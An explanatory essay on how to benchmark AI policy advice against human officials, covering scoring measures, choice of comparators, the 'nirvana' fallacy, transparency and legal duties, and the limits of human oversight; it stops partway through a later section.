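# Benchmarking AI policy advice against the record of human officials

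## How policy advice can be scored, and against whom

Policy advice is the analysis a decision-maker receives before making a choice: summaries of evidence, forecasts, estimates of what each option would do, and recommendations. Civil servants, intelligence analysts, central bank staff and outside experts have long supplied it. Governments now get some of it from AI, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents. The UK government, for instance, has built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to a consultation by theme.

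Whether an AI's policy advice is good enough depends on the comparator, which is what the AI's performance is measured against. One comparator is a fixed standard, a level of accuracy, legality or procedure that the advice must reach regardless of how well officials do. Another is the institutional baseline, the measured performance of the officials or agency now doing the task, under their usual time limits and procedures. Two people who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether a ministry should use the system if they use different comparators.

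### What an outcome can test

Advice combines four tasks, and later events can test only some of them.

Event forecasts are the easiest part of policy advice to check. If an analyst gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of holding until June, we can see in June whether it held.

Estimating what each option would do is harder, because it means comparing what happens with a policy to what would happen without it, and only one of the two takes place. If youth unemployment falls after a hiring subsidy, it might have fallen anyway. A test needs comparable people who did not get the policy. The best way to find them is a randomized trial, which decides by chance who gets the policy, so that only luck or the policy can explain a difference in results. The trial measures the treatment effect, which is the change in an outcome that the policy causes.

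To score a summary of evidence, someone has to check it against the sources, because later events won't show whether it was faithful. For a summary of 2,000 consultation replies, that means going back to the replies, and careful readers may disagree about what a reply meant.

Recommending an option depends on the other tasks and also requires a judgement about what matters, such as how many minutes of commuting a safer road is worth. Outcomes can refute the estimates behind a recommendation, but they can't settle how to weigh competing goals. The options that the minister turned down have no outcomes to observe.

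*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) gives an idea of how much advice cannot be tested. It examined about six years of reports from one division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit and found 3,881 separate judgements. Of these, 59.7% were unconditional forecasts, 15.0% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and 25.3% were explanations of past or current events. The researchers scored only the unconditional forecasts, and had to drop some of those too. About 16% used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert into a probability, and about a fifth of the remainder had no clear outcome. That left 1,514 forecasts, or 39% of the judgements. The conditional judgements they had to exclude are the closest to what a minister asks when choosing between options.

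Skill at one task is also weak evidence of skill at another. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), three LLMs predicted individual people's climate beliefs, policy support and environmental action. Their average error was 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the 23.0 and 23.7 points for two baseline models fitted to people's real answers. The paper measures error on treatment effects separately, as the gap between the predicted and observed average effect. It argues that close predictions of people's answers do not show that a model can predict what would change those answers.

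In *Validating Claims About AI*, a paper for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly (accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which cannot (intelligence). They ask whether a claim matches what the test measured. A good forecasting score therefore supports the claim that a system forecasts events of that kind well, but not the claim that it gives good policy advice, so each of the four tasks needs its own score.

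### Four measures

For forecasts of events the usual measure is the **Brier score**, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

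The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, while today's runs from 0 to 1. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p and states f, her expected score on today's scale is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only (f − p)² depends on what she states, so she gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating exactly what she believes.

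**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% occur. To put a number on it, Mandel and Barnes group the forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with its results:

Calibration index = (1/N) × Σ n × (f − s)²

In this formula n is the number of forecasts in a group, f the probability stated for that group, and s the share of its events that happened. Zero is perfect. But calibration alone is a poor guide to usefulness. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every morning, has perfect calibration and is no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. What she lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that will happen than to those that won't. The Brier score combines the two:

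Brier score = b(1 − b) − discrimination index + calibration index

The base rate b is the share of all events that happened, so b(1 − b) reflects how uncertain the questions were to begin with. The discrimination index, (1/N) × Σ n × (s − b)², grows as the groups' results move apart.

For estimates of what a policy would do, researchers usually give the **error in standard deviations (SD)**. The SD of an outcome measures how widely it varies from person to person, and dividing by it puts test scores, incomes and school attendance on one scale:

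Error in SD units = (predicted effect − measured effect) / SD of the outcome

If an adviser predicts that tutoring will raise test scores by 6 points, a trial finds a gain of 3, and scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, the error is 3 points, or 0.15 SD, and the squared error is 0.0225. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, averages the squared errors within each research paper and then weights all papers equally, so a paper with a hundred results counts no more than a paper with five.

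The measured effect is itself uncertain, because a trial covers a limited number of people. Part of the gap between forecast and result is therefore the trial's own noise. Where the trial reports a standard error (SE), its estimate of that noise, Vivalt subtracts the square of it:

Adjusted squared error = (predicted effect − measured effect)² − SE²

If the tutoring trial had a standard error of 0.05 SD, the squared error would fall from 0.0225 to 0.0200.

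Evaluators score tools that sort text, such as Consult, with the **F1 score**, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the AI's labels agree with a human reviewer's. It combines precision, the share of the AI's labels that the reviewer also gave, and recall, the share of the reviewer's labels that the AI also gave.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the AI tags 50 replies with the theme "cost", a reviewer tags 60, and they agree on 40. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80; recall is 40/60, or 0.67; F1 is 0.73. Swapping the AI and the reviewer swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so one can also use F1 to score two human reviewers against each other. F1 measures only agreement, so it can be high even when both readers have misread the replies.

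### Ten programmes, four advisers

The choice of comparator matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. An agency reviews ten similar job-training programmes and gives each an 80% chance of success, while an AI gives each 60%. Six of the ten succeed.

For the agency, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Six successes and four failures total 2.80, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.28. The same calculation for the AI gives 0.24. The table also includes a coin-tosser, who always says 50%, and a selective adviser, whose forecasts were on the right side of 50% for every programme but never close to certain.

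| Adviser | Stated chance of success | Calibration index | Discrimination index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| AI | 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Selective adviser | 70% for the six that succeeded, 30% for the four that failed | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The AI beats the agency but barely beats a coin toss, and it would fail by a wide margin if the ministry had set a fixed standard of 0.10. Whether the AI is good enough therefore depends on the comparator.

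The AI is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all between programmes that succeed and those that fail. It beats the agency only because it is less optimistic, and neither would help a minister with money for only six programmes decide which to fund. Only the selective adviser would help with that choice, although it has the worst calibration index of the four. Ten programmes is also a very small sample. With one more success the AI and the agency would have tied, and with two more the agency would have won.

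The assessment of Consult also depends on the standard used. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures and reported an F1 of 0.76, which they describe as "generally considered 'good'", a loose fixed standard. On a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other, so the tool did well by comparison. Under a fixed standard of 0.80, one of Consult's two scores would have passed, but the other would have failed, as would the human reviewers' score.

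### The possible comparators

The easiest comparator to beat is usually a simple rule, such as always predicting the past average. Brier reasoned that a forecaster who can't tell one day from another should state the long-run frequency of rain. In his sample of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The forecaster scored a better 0.19, so the forecaster knew something about particular days. In the job-training example, if 60% of earlier programmes had succeeded, predicting the past average would earn the same score as the AI.

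Comparing forecasters with simple rules matters even more for policy effects, because many programmes change little and a forecaster can get a small error just by predicting small effects. Vivalt also scores the rules "always predict zero" (mean squared error 0.040 for results released since May 2026) and "predict the average effect in the other papers" (0.035). A forecaster has to beat those figures before a low error counts as skill.

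A benchmark that compares AI with people has to specify which people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is sensible for measuring general ability, but a system could match those adults and still know far less about pensions than the typical official in a pensions ministry. *BetterBench* (2024), which grades the quality of AI benchmarks, gives full marks for human comparison only to those that report a human score and explain how they got it, including whether the people were average or expert.

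Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, are at the top of the human range. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, put the same 200 questions to superforecasters and to members of the public, and scored the two groups separately. They also use the combined crowd forecast from prediction markets and forecasting sites, both as a competitor and as a temporary substitute for the outcome. Until a market question resolves, they score everyone by the distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Few ministries employ superforecasters, so an AI that forecasts less accurately than they do would not necessarily make a ministry's advice worse.

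Many officials will work with the AI, so an official who does the task with AI help is a separate comparator. That score cannot be worked out from the scores of the official alone and the AI alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of evidence appraisal in which people working with AI reached 89–96% accuracy and outperformed both people and AI on their own. It also cites a study in which making the AI more accurate could make the team worse, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. Kulveit and colleagues still want to keep tests of AI alone, arguing that these answer a different question.

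Scoring against a fixed standard requires no human comparison. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, passes a spreadsheet if its results are correct and it largely follows the conventions of the trade. The paper reports no human pass rate, arguing that the rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that there is no standard choice for any of these. This is a fair objection to measuring "human performance" in general, but it has less force against an institutional baseline, because a particular agency's actual staff, deadlines and review process determine these conditions.

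### Why an agency's record is not an official's record

The remaining comparator is the agency's final product, which can differ a good deal from what any one official thinks. Mandel and Barnes call an intelligence forecast an "organizational product". An analyst drafts it, a manager reviews it, and other experts and officials usually comment on it. These steps may catch errors, but they may also soften a sharp judgement so that everyone can agree to it.

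How an official's advice scores can depend on which version of its wording is used. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the document that reached President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. The Chiefs were doubtful about a plan that failed if their internal figure is the record, but they misled the president if the document is. The Canadian analysts' numbers also appeared only in internal versions of their reports, so their measured accuracy applies to those numbers and not to the wording their readers received.

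Friedman and colleagues also measured how vagueness affects accuracy. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the coarser steps that common verbal expressions imply, including the seven categories in US intelligence guidelines, and accuracy consistently fell. An agency whose analysts are as good as the AI could therefore still score worse if its house style calls for verbal expressions instead of numbers.

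The record also depends on the seniority of the officials being scored. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, makes its own economic forecasts after seeing those of the Federal Reserve's staff. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, found that the best way to combine the two sets of forecasts for inflation and unemployment was to give the staff's essentially all the weight; the result for growth was less clear. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that in more recent years the policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. The Federal Reserve therefore has at least two forecasting records, and which is better has changed over time.

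Deadlines and politics also shape officials' advice. Officials seldom choose their questions and often have to answer before the evidence is available. A ministry may have to assume that its government's policies will go ahead and work as planned, whatever its economists privately expect. An AI that answers the same question without having to satisfy a minister or colleagues is doing a somewhat different job. If it scores better, the reason could be better analysis or just freedom from those pressures, and a ministry that puts the AI's draft through its usual clearance process may lose part of the gain.

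## The case for comparing AI with what officials achieve now

Officials' performance may be awkward to measure, but if an AI doesn't do a ministry's analysis, officials will. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that this makes officials the right comparator. An algorithm is a series of steps that leads to a result, so they apply the word to the workings of an official's mind and to the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. To critics who complain that AI is complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, they reply that government already runs on human algorithms that are arguably more complex and easier to abuse, so the question is "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". Coglianese made the same point in an earlier report, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, writing that government cannot replace AI with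 "a Platonic ideal".

Most of their examples are decisions about individual cases, such as who gets a benefit or which factory to inspect. Policy advice is a different kind of work, but Coglianese suggests that machine learning combined with simulations could help select the best of several rules that people have drafted, which is close to comparing options for a minister.

### How officials go wrong

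A companion piece, *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022), sorts the failings of individual judgement into six groups. The first is physical. Working memory is small, tired people think slowly and forget things, and memory declines with age. The second, system neglect, is overreacting to a signal and paying too little attention to the system that produced it. Loss aversion makes people dislike a loss far more than they like a gain of the same size. Hindsight makes past events look more predictable than they were, and vivid recent disasters make similar ones seem more likely. People also favour evidence for what they already believe, and race and gender affect their judgements even when they don't intend it.

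These failings could damage advice. An analyst who has just lived through a banking crisis may overrate the chance of another, and one who helped design a programme may interpret its evaluation too favourably. Coglianese and Lai also cite evidence from everyday government. Judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Elected politicians who assess public and private schools give more weight to information that fits their prior beliefs.

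Review by colleagues may not correct such errors, because research that Coglianese and Lai cite generally finds that groups exaggerate a bias their members share. In groups, the wish for consensus can also suppress dissent (groupthink), and people may put in less effort when others share the work (social loafing).

A group can produce an incoherent result even when its members are diligent and have clear views. Suppose three ministers rank three options. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. There is no overall favourite, and if they vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the outcome.

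The prominent human failures that Coglianese and Lai cite are the US response to COVID-19, the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger and the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which President Kennedy and his advisers asked few questions about risks and fallback plans. Coglianese and Lai do not claim that AI would have prevented any of these failures. They also cite an estimate that half of all decisions within organisations fail.

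All this is good evidence that officials err in predictable ways, but weak evidence of how often they err, because disasters are not a representative sample of their decisions. A 50% failure rate also means little without the rate for similar decisions made with AI. Measured accuracy, which a later section covers, is the better guide.

Some studies compare machine learning directly with officials' decisions. One estimated that if judges used it to decide who gets bail, they could jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime. Another estimated that environmental regulators who used it to choose which facilities to inspect could identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are projections of what would happen if agencies adopted the tools, and both concern tasks with thousands of similar past cases.

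### Their conditions for adopting AI

Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case, and to avoid automation altogether if a task fails any of four preconditions.

- **Adequate resources.** The agency needs the money, staff, computing power and security to build, test and oversee the system.
- **A clear and precise goal.** Machine learning optimises a mathematically defined objective, so "be fair" won't do. Someone has to define fairness and specify how much accuracy to give up for it.
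- **Enough data.** The task must recur often enough to leave a large record. Coglianese contrasts X-rays of miners' lungs, which are plentiful and alike, with asylum claims, where each applicant's "well-founded fear" may rest on unique circumstances.
- **External validity.** The training data must resemble the cases the system will face. A model that forecasts employment well in ordinary years may fail in a pandemic. Human judgement may fail then too, so the authors ask only that the AI hold up better than the human alternative.

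A precise goal can still be the wrong one. Coglianese describes how US regulators once set packaging standards for medicines and household chemicals by how well the packages resisted children. Adults also struggled with the packages and many left them open, so the regulators had to redefine the goal. An AI that optimises a ministry's forecasting score could similarly miss something important.

These preconditions date from before ministries had general-purpose LLMs. An LLM comes already trained, so a ministry doesn't need thousands of past cases to build one, but it still needs past cases to test whether the LLM outperforms its staff, and it still has to define a good result. The comparative argument is therefore most useful for advice that ministries produce repeatedly, such as consultation summaries, economic forecasts and grant appraisals. For a decision that a country makes once in a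 generation, both the officials and the AI may lack a track record.

If a task meets the preconditions, the agency should ask whether the AI would demonstrably improve on the status quo. Coglianese and Lai look at three kinds of effect. The first is task performance, which covers accuracy, speed, cost and consistency. The second is the effect on the people who use the service. If callers now wait hours to speak to someone, an imperfect chatbot may serve them better. The third is the effect on everyone else, which is small when a system missorts a letter but could be grave when it licenses an unfit pilot.

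An AI may do better than officials on some criteria and worse on others. Coglianese doubts that officials can always combine the results into a single score, because a gain in efficiency and a heavier burden of errors on one racial group can't be measured in the same unit. He recommends a table that rates the human process and the AI separately on each criterion, with a plus, a minus or something in between. Someone then has to decide which criteria matter most. He notes that a slightly less accurate but much cheaper system might be acceptable for sorting mail, but not for spotting safety risks on oil rigs.

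### Comparing one real institution with another

Economists debated a version of this question in the 1960s. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that government or some other body not driven by profit would need to finance research. Harold Demsetz replied in a 1969 article, *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint*, that Arrow had examined only one of the alternatives. Even if the market fell short of the ideal, Demsetz argued, it did not follow that government would do better.

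Demsetz called this mistake the "nirvana approach", which means comparing an existing institution with an ideal and concluding from any gap that the institution is inefficient. He preferred a "comparative institution approach", which compares the real alternatives to find the one that would do best. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech about financial regulation, Peirce borrows an illustration from the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera competition between two singers hears the first make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

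Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was prone to three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) explains. All three can occur in arguments about AI.

A ministry commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy when it rejects an AI for its errors without checking how many errors its own staff make.

The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore the resources an improvement would require. Demsetz pointed out that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because extracting it would cost too much, and nobody calls this inefficient. Similarly, a ministry could require someone to check every line of an AI's summary against the sources, but it would have to take the staff time into account.

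The "people could be different" fallacy is the mistake of ignoring human nature. Arrow pointed out that insured people take less care. Demsetz answered that this is a cost of insuring actual people, and that an efficient arrangement has to allow for it. A plan that relies on officials never tiring or deferring to their bosses has the same flaw.

Demsetz's argument can also count against AI, because a ministry that compares its actual staff with the AI described in a sales brochure is comparing a real institution with an ideal one. Peirce retells an episode from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planning, in which a computer scientist in the 1960s runs a program to optimise potato deliveries in Moscow. He has not visited the cold stores, interviewed their managers or ridden on the trucks, and the program does not work.

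Coglianese and Lai come close to this error when they write that human limitations "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools". A list of human failings can't make that case, because it doesn't show how well AI would perform. Their requirement of demonstrable improvement is the remedy. The mistake seems easy to make. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of making it in an earlier article on property rights, which claimed to compare several institutions but examined only one.

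### What an ideal standard can cost

Suppose a health ministry wants early warning of hospital bed shortages. In a typical winter there are 100 shortages, and its officials predict 60 of them. An AI tool predicts 75, with the same number of false alarms. The ministry requires any AI it uses to predict 90, so it rejects the tool and keeps relying on its officials' predictions. Each winter, 15 more shortages arrive without warning than if the ministry had used the tool. If the developers need three winters to reach 90, that adds up to 45 more shortages without warning.

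The officials would have failed the rule too, but nobody applied it to them. Applying it to both would leave the ministry with no warnings, which is worse than relying on either. When a ministry must use some procedure and every available one is imperfect, it can't choose between them by a pass mark alone. A high standard could still be worthwhile if it led the developers to reach 90 sooner, but its defenders have to count the warnings lost in the meantime.

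### The double standard on transparency

People often expect AI to be able to explain its decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that this holds AI to a higher standard than people. Their main example is a 2018 report on AI by a UK House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in certain safety-critical areas, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The committee also thought that an AI that could substantially affect someone's life should not be used unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delay. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers in those fields can't provide such transparency either.

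The reasons people give for a decision may not describe how they reached it. A loan officer may go largely by a first impression and then cite the applicant's income. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, which applies the usual demands on AI to people, mentions an experiment in which researchers hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at arbitrary words. The subjects later invented absurd reasons for the judgements that resulted.

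Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation. They would ask AI for the same kind of explanation we accept from officials, which gives the reasons that justify a choice but not the inner workings behind it. A minister who asks why an AI advises against a bypass wants a reason, such as that the traffic forecasts look too high. A printout of the model's weights would not help, just as a scan of a human adviser's brain would not.

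Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people do apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) report for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this happens because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. But people can hold a view for a bad reason and still be right, so the experiments don't settle whether AI should face a higher standard.

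Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that AI should be held to a stricter standard of transparency than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but says that what we can't see in AI may be more dangerous. Human thought is opaque in ways that evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Hill expects human racism to keep its familiar forms, but thinks an AI's may take new forms that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, for two specific kinds of situation.

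Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since the outcome of a disability claim can depend on which official handles it. But he identifies a real gap in comparing only average error rates. If an AI and an official are each wrong 10% of the time, but a supervisor knows to look for the kinds of mistakes the official makes, the official is the safer adviser. Coglianese and Lai count consistency as an advantage of AI, but it can make this problem worse, because a single system that serves every department can repeat the same mistake in all of them. A defender of the comparative view can respond by comparing the kinds of error as well as the number, though a short trial may not reveal rare errors.

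### Which humans?

The case for comparing AI with typical officials is that they do the job now. If a ministry is considering giving their work to an AI, it stands to gain or lose the difference between their performance and the AI's. Coglianese therefore calls performance against the status quo the "ultimate test". On this view, it doesn't matter whether a brilliant forecaster could beat the AI if the ministry doesn't employ one.

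The case for comparing AI with **the best available forecasters** is that a ministry may be able to hire some superforecasters or pay for their forecasts. If so, they are one of the real alternatives that Demsetz wanted compared, and an AI that beats only the typical official may be the second-best choice. A small panel might answer the treasury's twenty most important questions each quarter, but it couldn't read every reply to every consultation. For work they can't take on, the best forecasters still show how much room for improvement remains, but their superiority is no reason to reject an AI that beats the people who do that work now.

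The case for testing **assisted officials** is that many ministries will use AI to help their staff and have no plans to replace them. Coglianese distinguishes three roles for an AI, and each calls for a different comparison. As an input, the AI gives an official one more thing to consider, so the ministry should compare officials who have it with officials who don't. As a default, its answer stands unless an official overrides it, so the test has to include the overrides officials actually make. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticises policies that rely on such oversight. Comparing AI alone with an official alone is the right test only for the third role, in which the AI makes the final decision.

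Some invented Brier scores show how the three answers can diverge.

| Who makes the forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Typical officials | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 0.17 |
| Officials with AI help | 0.15 |
| Outside panel of superforecasters | 0.13 |

The AI beats the officials, but replacing them with it would be a mistake, because officials who use the AI do better than the AI alone. If the panel is expensive, the ministry might use it for a few major questions and assisted officials for everything else. A test that compared the AI only with typical officials could not support either conclusion.

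The baseline also changes as officials adopt AI. Once a ministry's staff routinely use it, a new system that would work alone has to outperform AI-assisted officials, and an old score for unaided officials would be the wrong comparison.

### Three objections

#### The baseline may be a low bar

If an agency's forecasts are worse than a coin toss, as in the job-training example, beating them is no great achievement. Defenders of the comparative view can agree, because they claim only that the ministry should prefer the better of its options, even if that option isn't good.

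The comparative view does not require anyone to discard ideals. In a 1969 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz allowed that analysts may use an ideal norm to measure how far "all practical alternatives of interest" fall short, but he opposed measuring only one of them. A ministry can therefore publish scores for the AI, the officials and a simple rule, along with the score it would like to reach. If all the forecasts are poor, the minister may do best to choose a policy that would work tolerably well whichever forecast is right.

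Coglianese argues that when a great deal depends on a decision, government has even more reason to use whatever performs best, which will sometimes be AI. This argument against setting a higher bar for AI in high-stakes decisions is persuasive as long as the measured performance covers the errors that matter most, but less so if the worst errors are too rare to have appeared in the test.

#### Adopters may choose a flattering baseline

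An agency that wants to buy a system, or a company that wants to sell one, can skew the comparison by choosing a year when officials did unusually badly. It can also give the officials being tested too little time, or test a lone junior analyst when the agency's real work goes through several rounds of review. This risk deserves attention because, as Zerilli and colleagues observe, many public-sector AI systems, perhaps most, come from arm's-length deals with software firms, and agencies usually treat the purchases as routine matters that need no minister's approval.

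Coglianese and Lai tell administrators to be wary of contractors' sales pitches, since the public will blame the agency if the system fails. They also recommend that agencies publish their validation data and consider outside peer review or audits. An agency could also run the AI alongside its officials before relying on it. These are sensible precautions, but publishing the data afterwards won't reveal the baselines that the agency tried and dropped. It would help more if someone with no stake in the purchase fixed the baseline before anyone saw the AI's results.

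Fixed standards are open to the same abuse, because someone has to choose the number. An agency that knows its tool scores 0.76 can set the threshold at 0.75 and claim that this is the appropriate level. With an institutional baseline, outsiders can at least ask who the officials were and how long they had.

#### A poor agency could be reformed instead

If officials give bad advice because they are overworked or afraid to contradict the minister, the obvious remedy is to hire more of them or protect them better. Comparing the AI with the agency as it is now leaves that option out.

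Coglianese and Lai answer that training and supervising people can be "costly or ineffective (or both)", and that correcting one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large workforce. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, their short essay in The Regulatory Review, illustrates the scale with the US tax authority, which in early 2022 estimated a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and planned to hire up to 10,000 more employees to work through the paper. Some biases are also hard to train away. According to Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), they can strongly influence even people whose job is to avoid them.

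Yet some reforms are cheap. Given what Friedman and colleagues found about vague wording, an agency might improve its advice just by letting analysts state numbers. It would make little sense to buy an AI to fix a problem that a change in writing rules could fix. Demsetz's approach handles this well if we apply the same standard to reforms and AI. The comparison should include reforms that someone has costed and tried, and AIs that someone has tested on the agency's own work. It should leave out reforms that would succeed only if officials became different people, and AIs that exist only in proposals.

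The two options also differ in how easily a ministry can reverse them. It can usually cancel a software contract, but if it has let its analysts go, it may take years to rebuild their expertise. Coglianese and Lai therefore advise agencies to evaluate a new system early, before the loss of human capital becomes irreversible. While the ministry still has its analysts, they can judge how well the system performs and do the work themselves if it disappoints.

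## The case for standards that AI must meet whatever officials achieve

Comparing an AI with officials shows a ministry which makes fewer mistakes. Defenders of fixed standards answer that some duties of government apply regardless of which makes fewer. A tax demand with no legal basis is unlawful even if the tax office sends fewer of them than it did last year. On this view, a ministry shouldn't use an AI for work where the AI can't meet such a duty. If officials don't meet it either, the ministry should correct them.

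### Duties that accuracy does not satisfy

The clearest duty is to act lawfully. If a minister follows advice to cut a benefit in a way that statute forbids, a court can strike down the cut even if the forecast of savings was accurate. Accurate forecasts don't make up for unlawful recommendations, so it makes little sense to average the two into a single score.

Government must also give reasons for its decisions. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes a duty to justify the legal grounds and the facts behind a decision, so that the person affected can understand and contest it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the reasons that count in administrative law are those the decision-maker relied on at the time. An agency may elaborate on them later but can't add new ones. Whether it gave adequate reasons is a separate question from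 whether it decided correctly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that reasons partly make up for the public's inability to watch officials as they decide.

An LLM can write a fluent list of reasons for anything it recommends, but the list may not describe what produced the recommendation. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the actual reasons exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of activity inside the model that people can't yet interpret. Zerilli and colleagues would reply that officials can't report their inner workings either.

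Policy advice partly avoids the problem, because the minister makes the decision and the law requires her reasons. If she checked the evidence that the AI cited and found it persuasive, she can truthfully say so. But if she followed the AI only because it is usually right, that is her reason, and a decision letter listing the AI's arguments would be misleading. *Record Sufficiency* cites the legal scholar Cobbe, who notes that English law may need a way for decision-makers to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

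Government should also treat like cases alike. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes a test in which commercial LLMs analysed the same policy document with the same detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms. Despite the checklist, Grok treated it mainly as an export control document and missed the safety provisions. Two departments with different suppliers could therefore give ministers different accounts of the same rule. An LLM's answers also vary with the prompt and settings, so the test doesn't prove that these differences are fixed.

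The last duty is to leave someone answerable. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can order an agency to pay compensation, but nobody can do either to software.

### Why human oversight may not be enough

Governments usually try to protect these duties by having a person check the AI's work. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for such checks. Twenty of them restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. The rest call for officials to have discretion to overrule the algorithm, or for their involvement to be "meaningful", a word that none of the policies defines.

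He objects that people are bad at this job. They tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and training reduces this automation bias without eliminating it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges with risk scores for defendants made the opposite mistake, often overruling recommendations to release people, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's advice doesn't reliably help, because it can lead people to trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

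Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making their own predictions.

He also argues that oversight can make an unsuitable system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no point in using a score that must never change a sentence.

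Oversight can also shift the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the companies had supplied the system, the department's leaders had chosen to use it, and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Most of this evidence concerns decisions about individuals and comes from before LLMs were in general use. Policy advisers often have more time than a police officer, and can check a summary against its sources. The results aren't all negative, either. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But he also found in experiments that people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, often without realising it. A minister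 with a precise forecast of a policy's cost might likewise give too much weight to cost.

### Justifying a system before use

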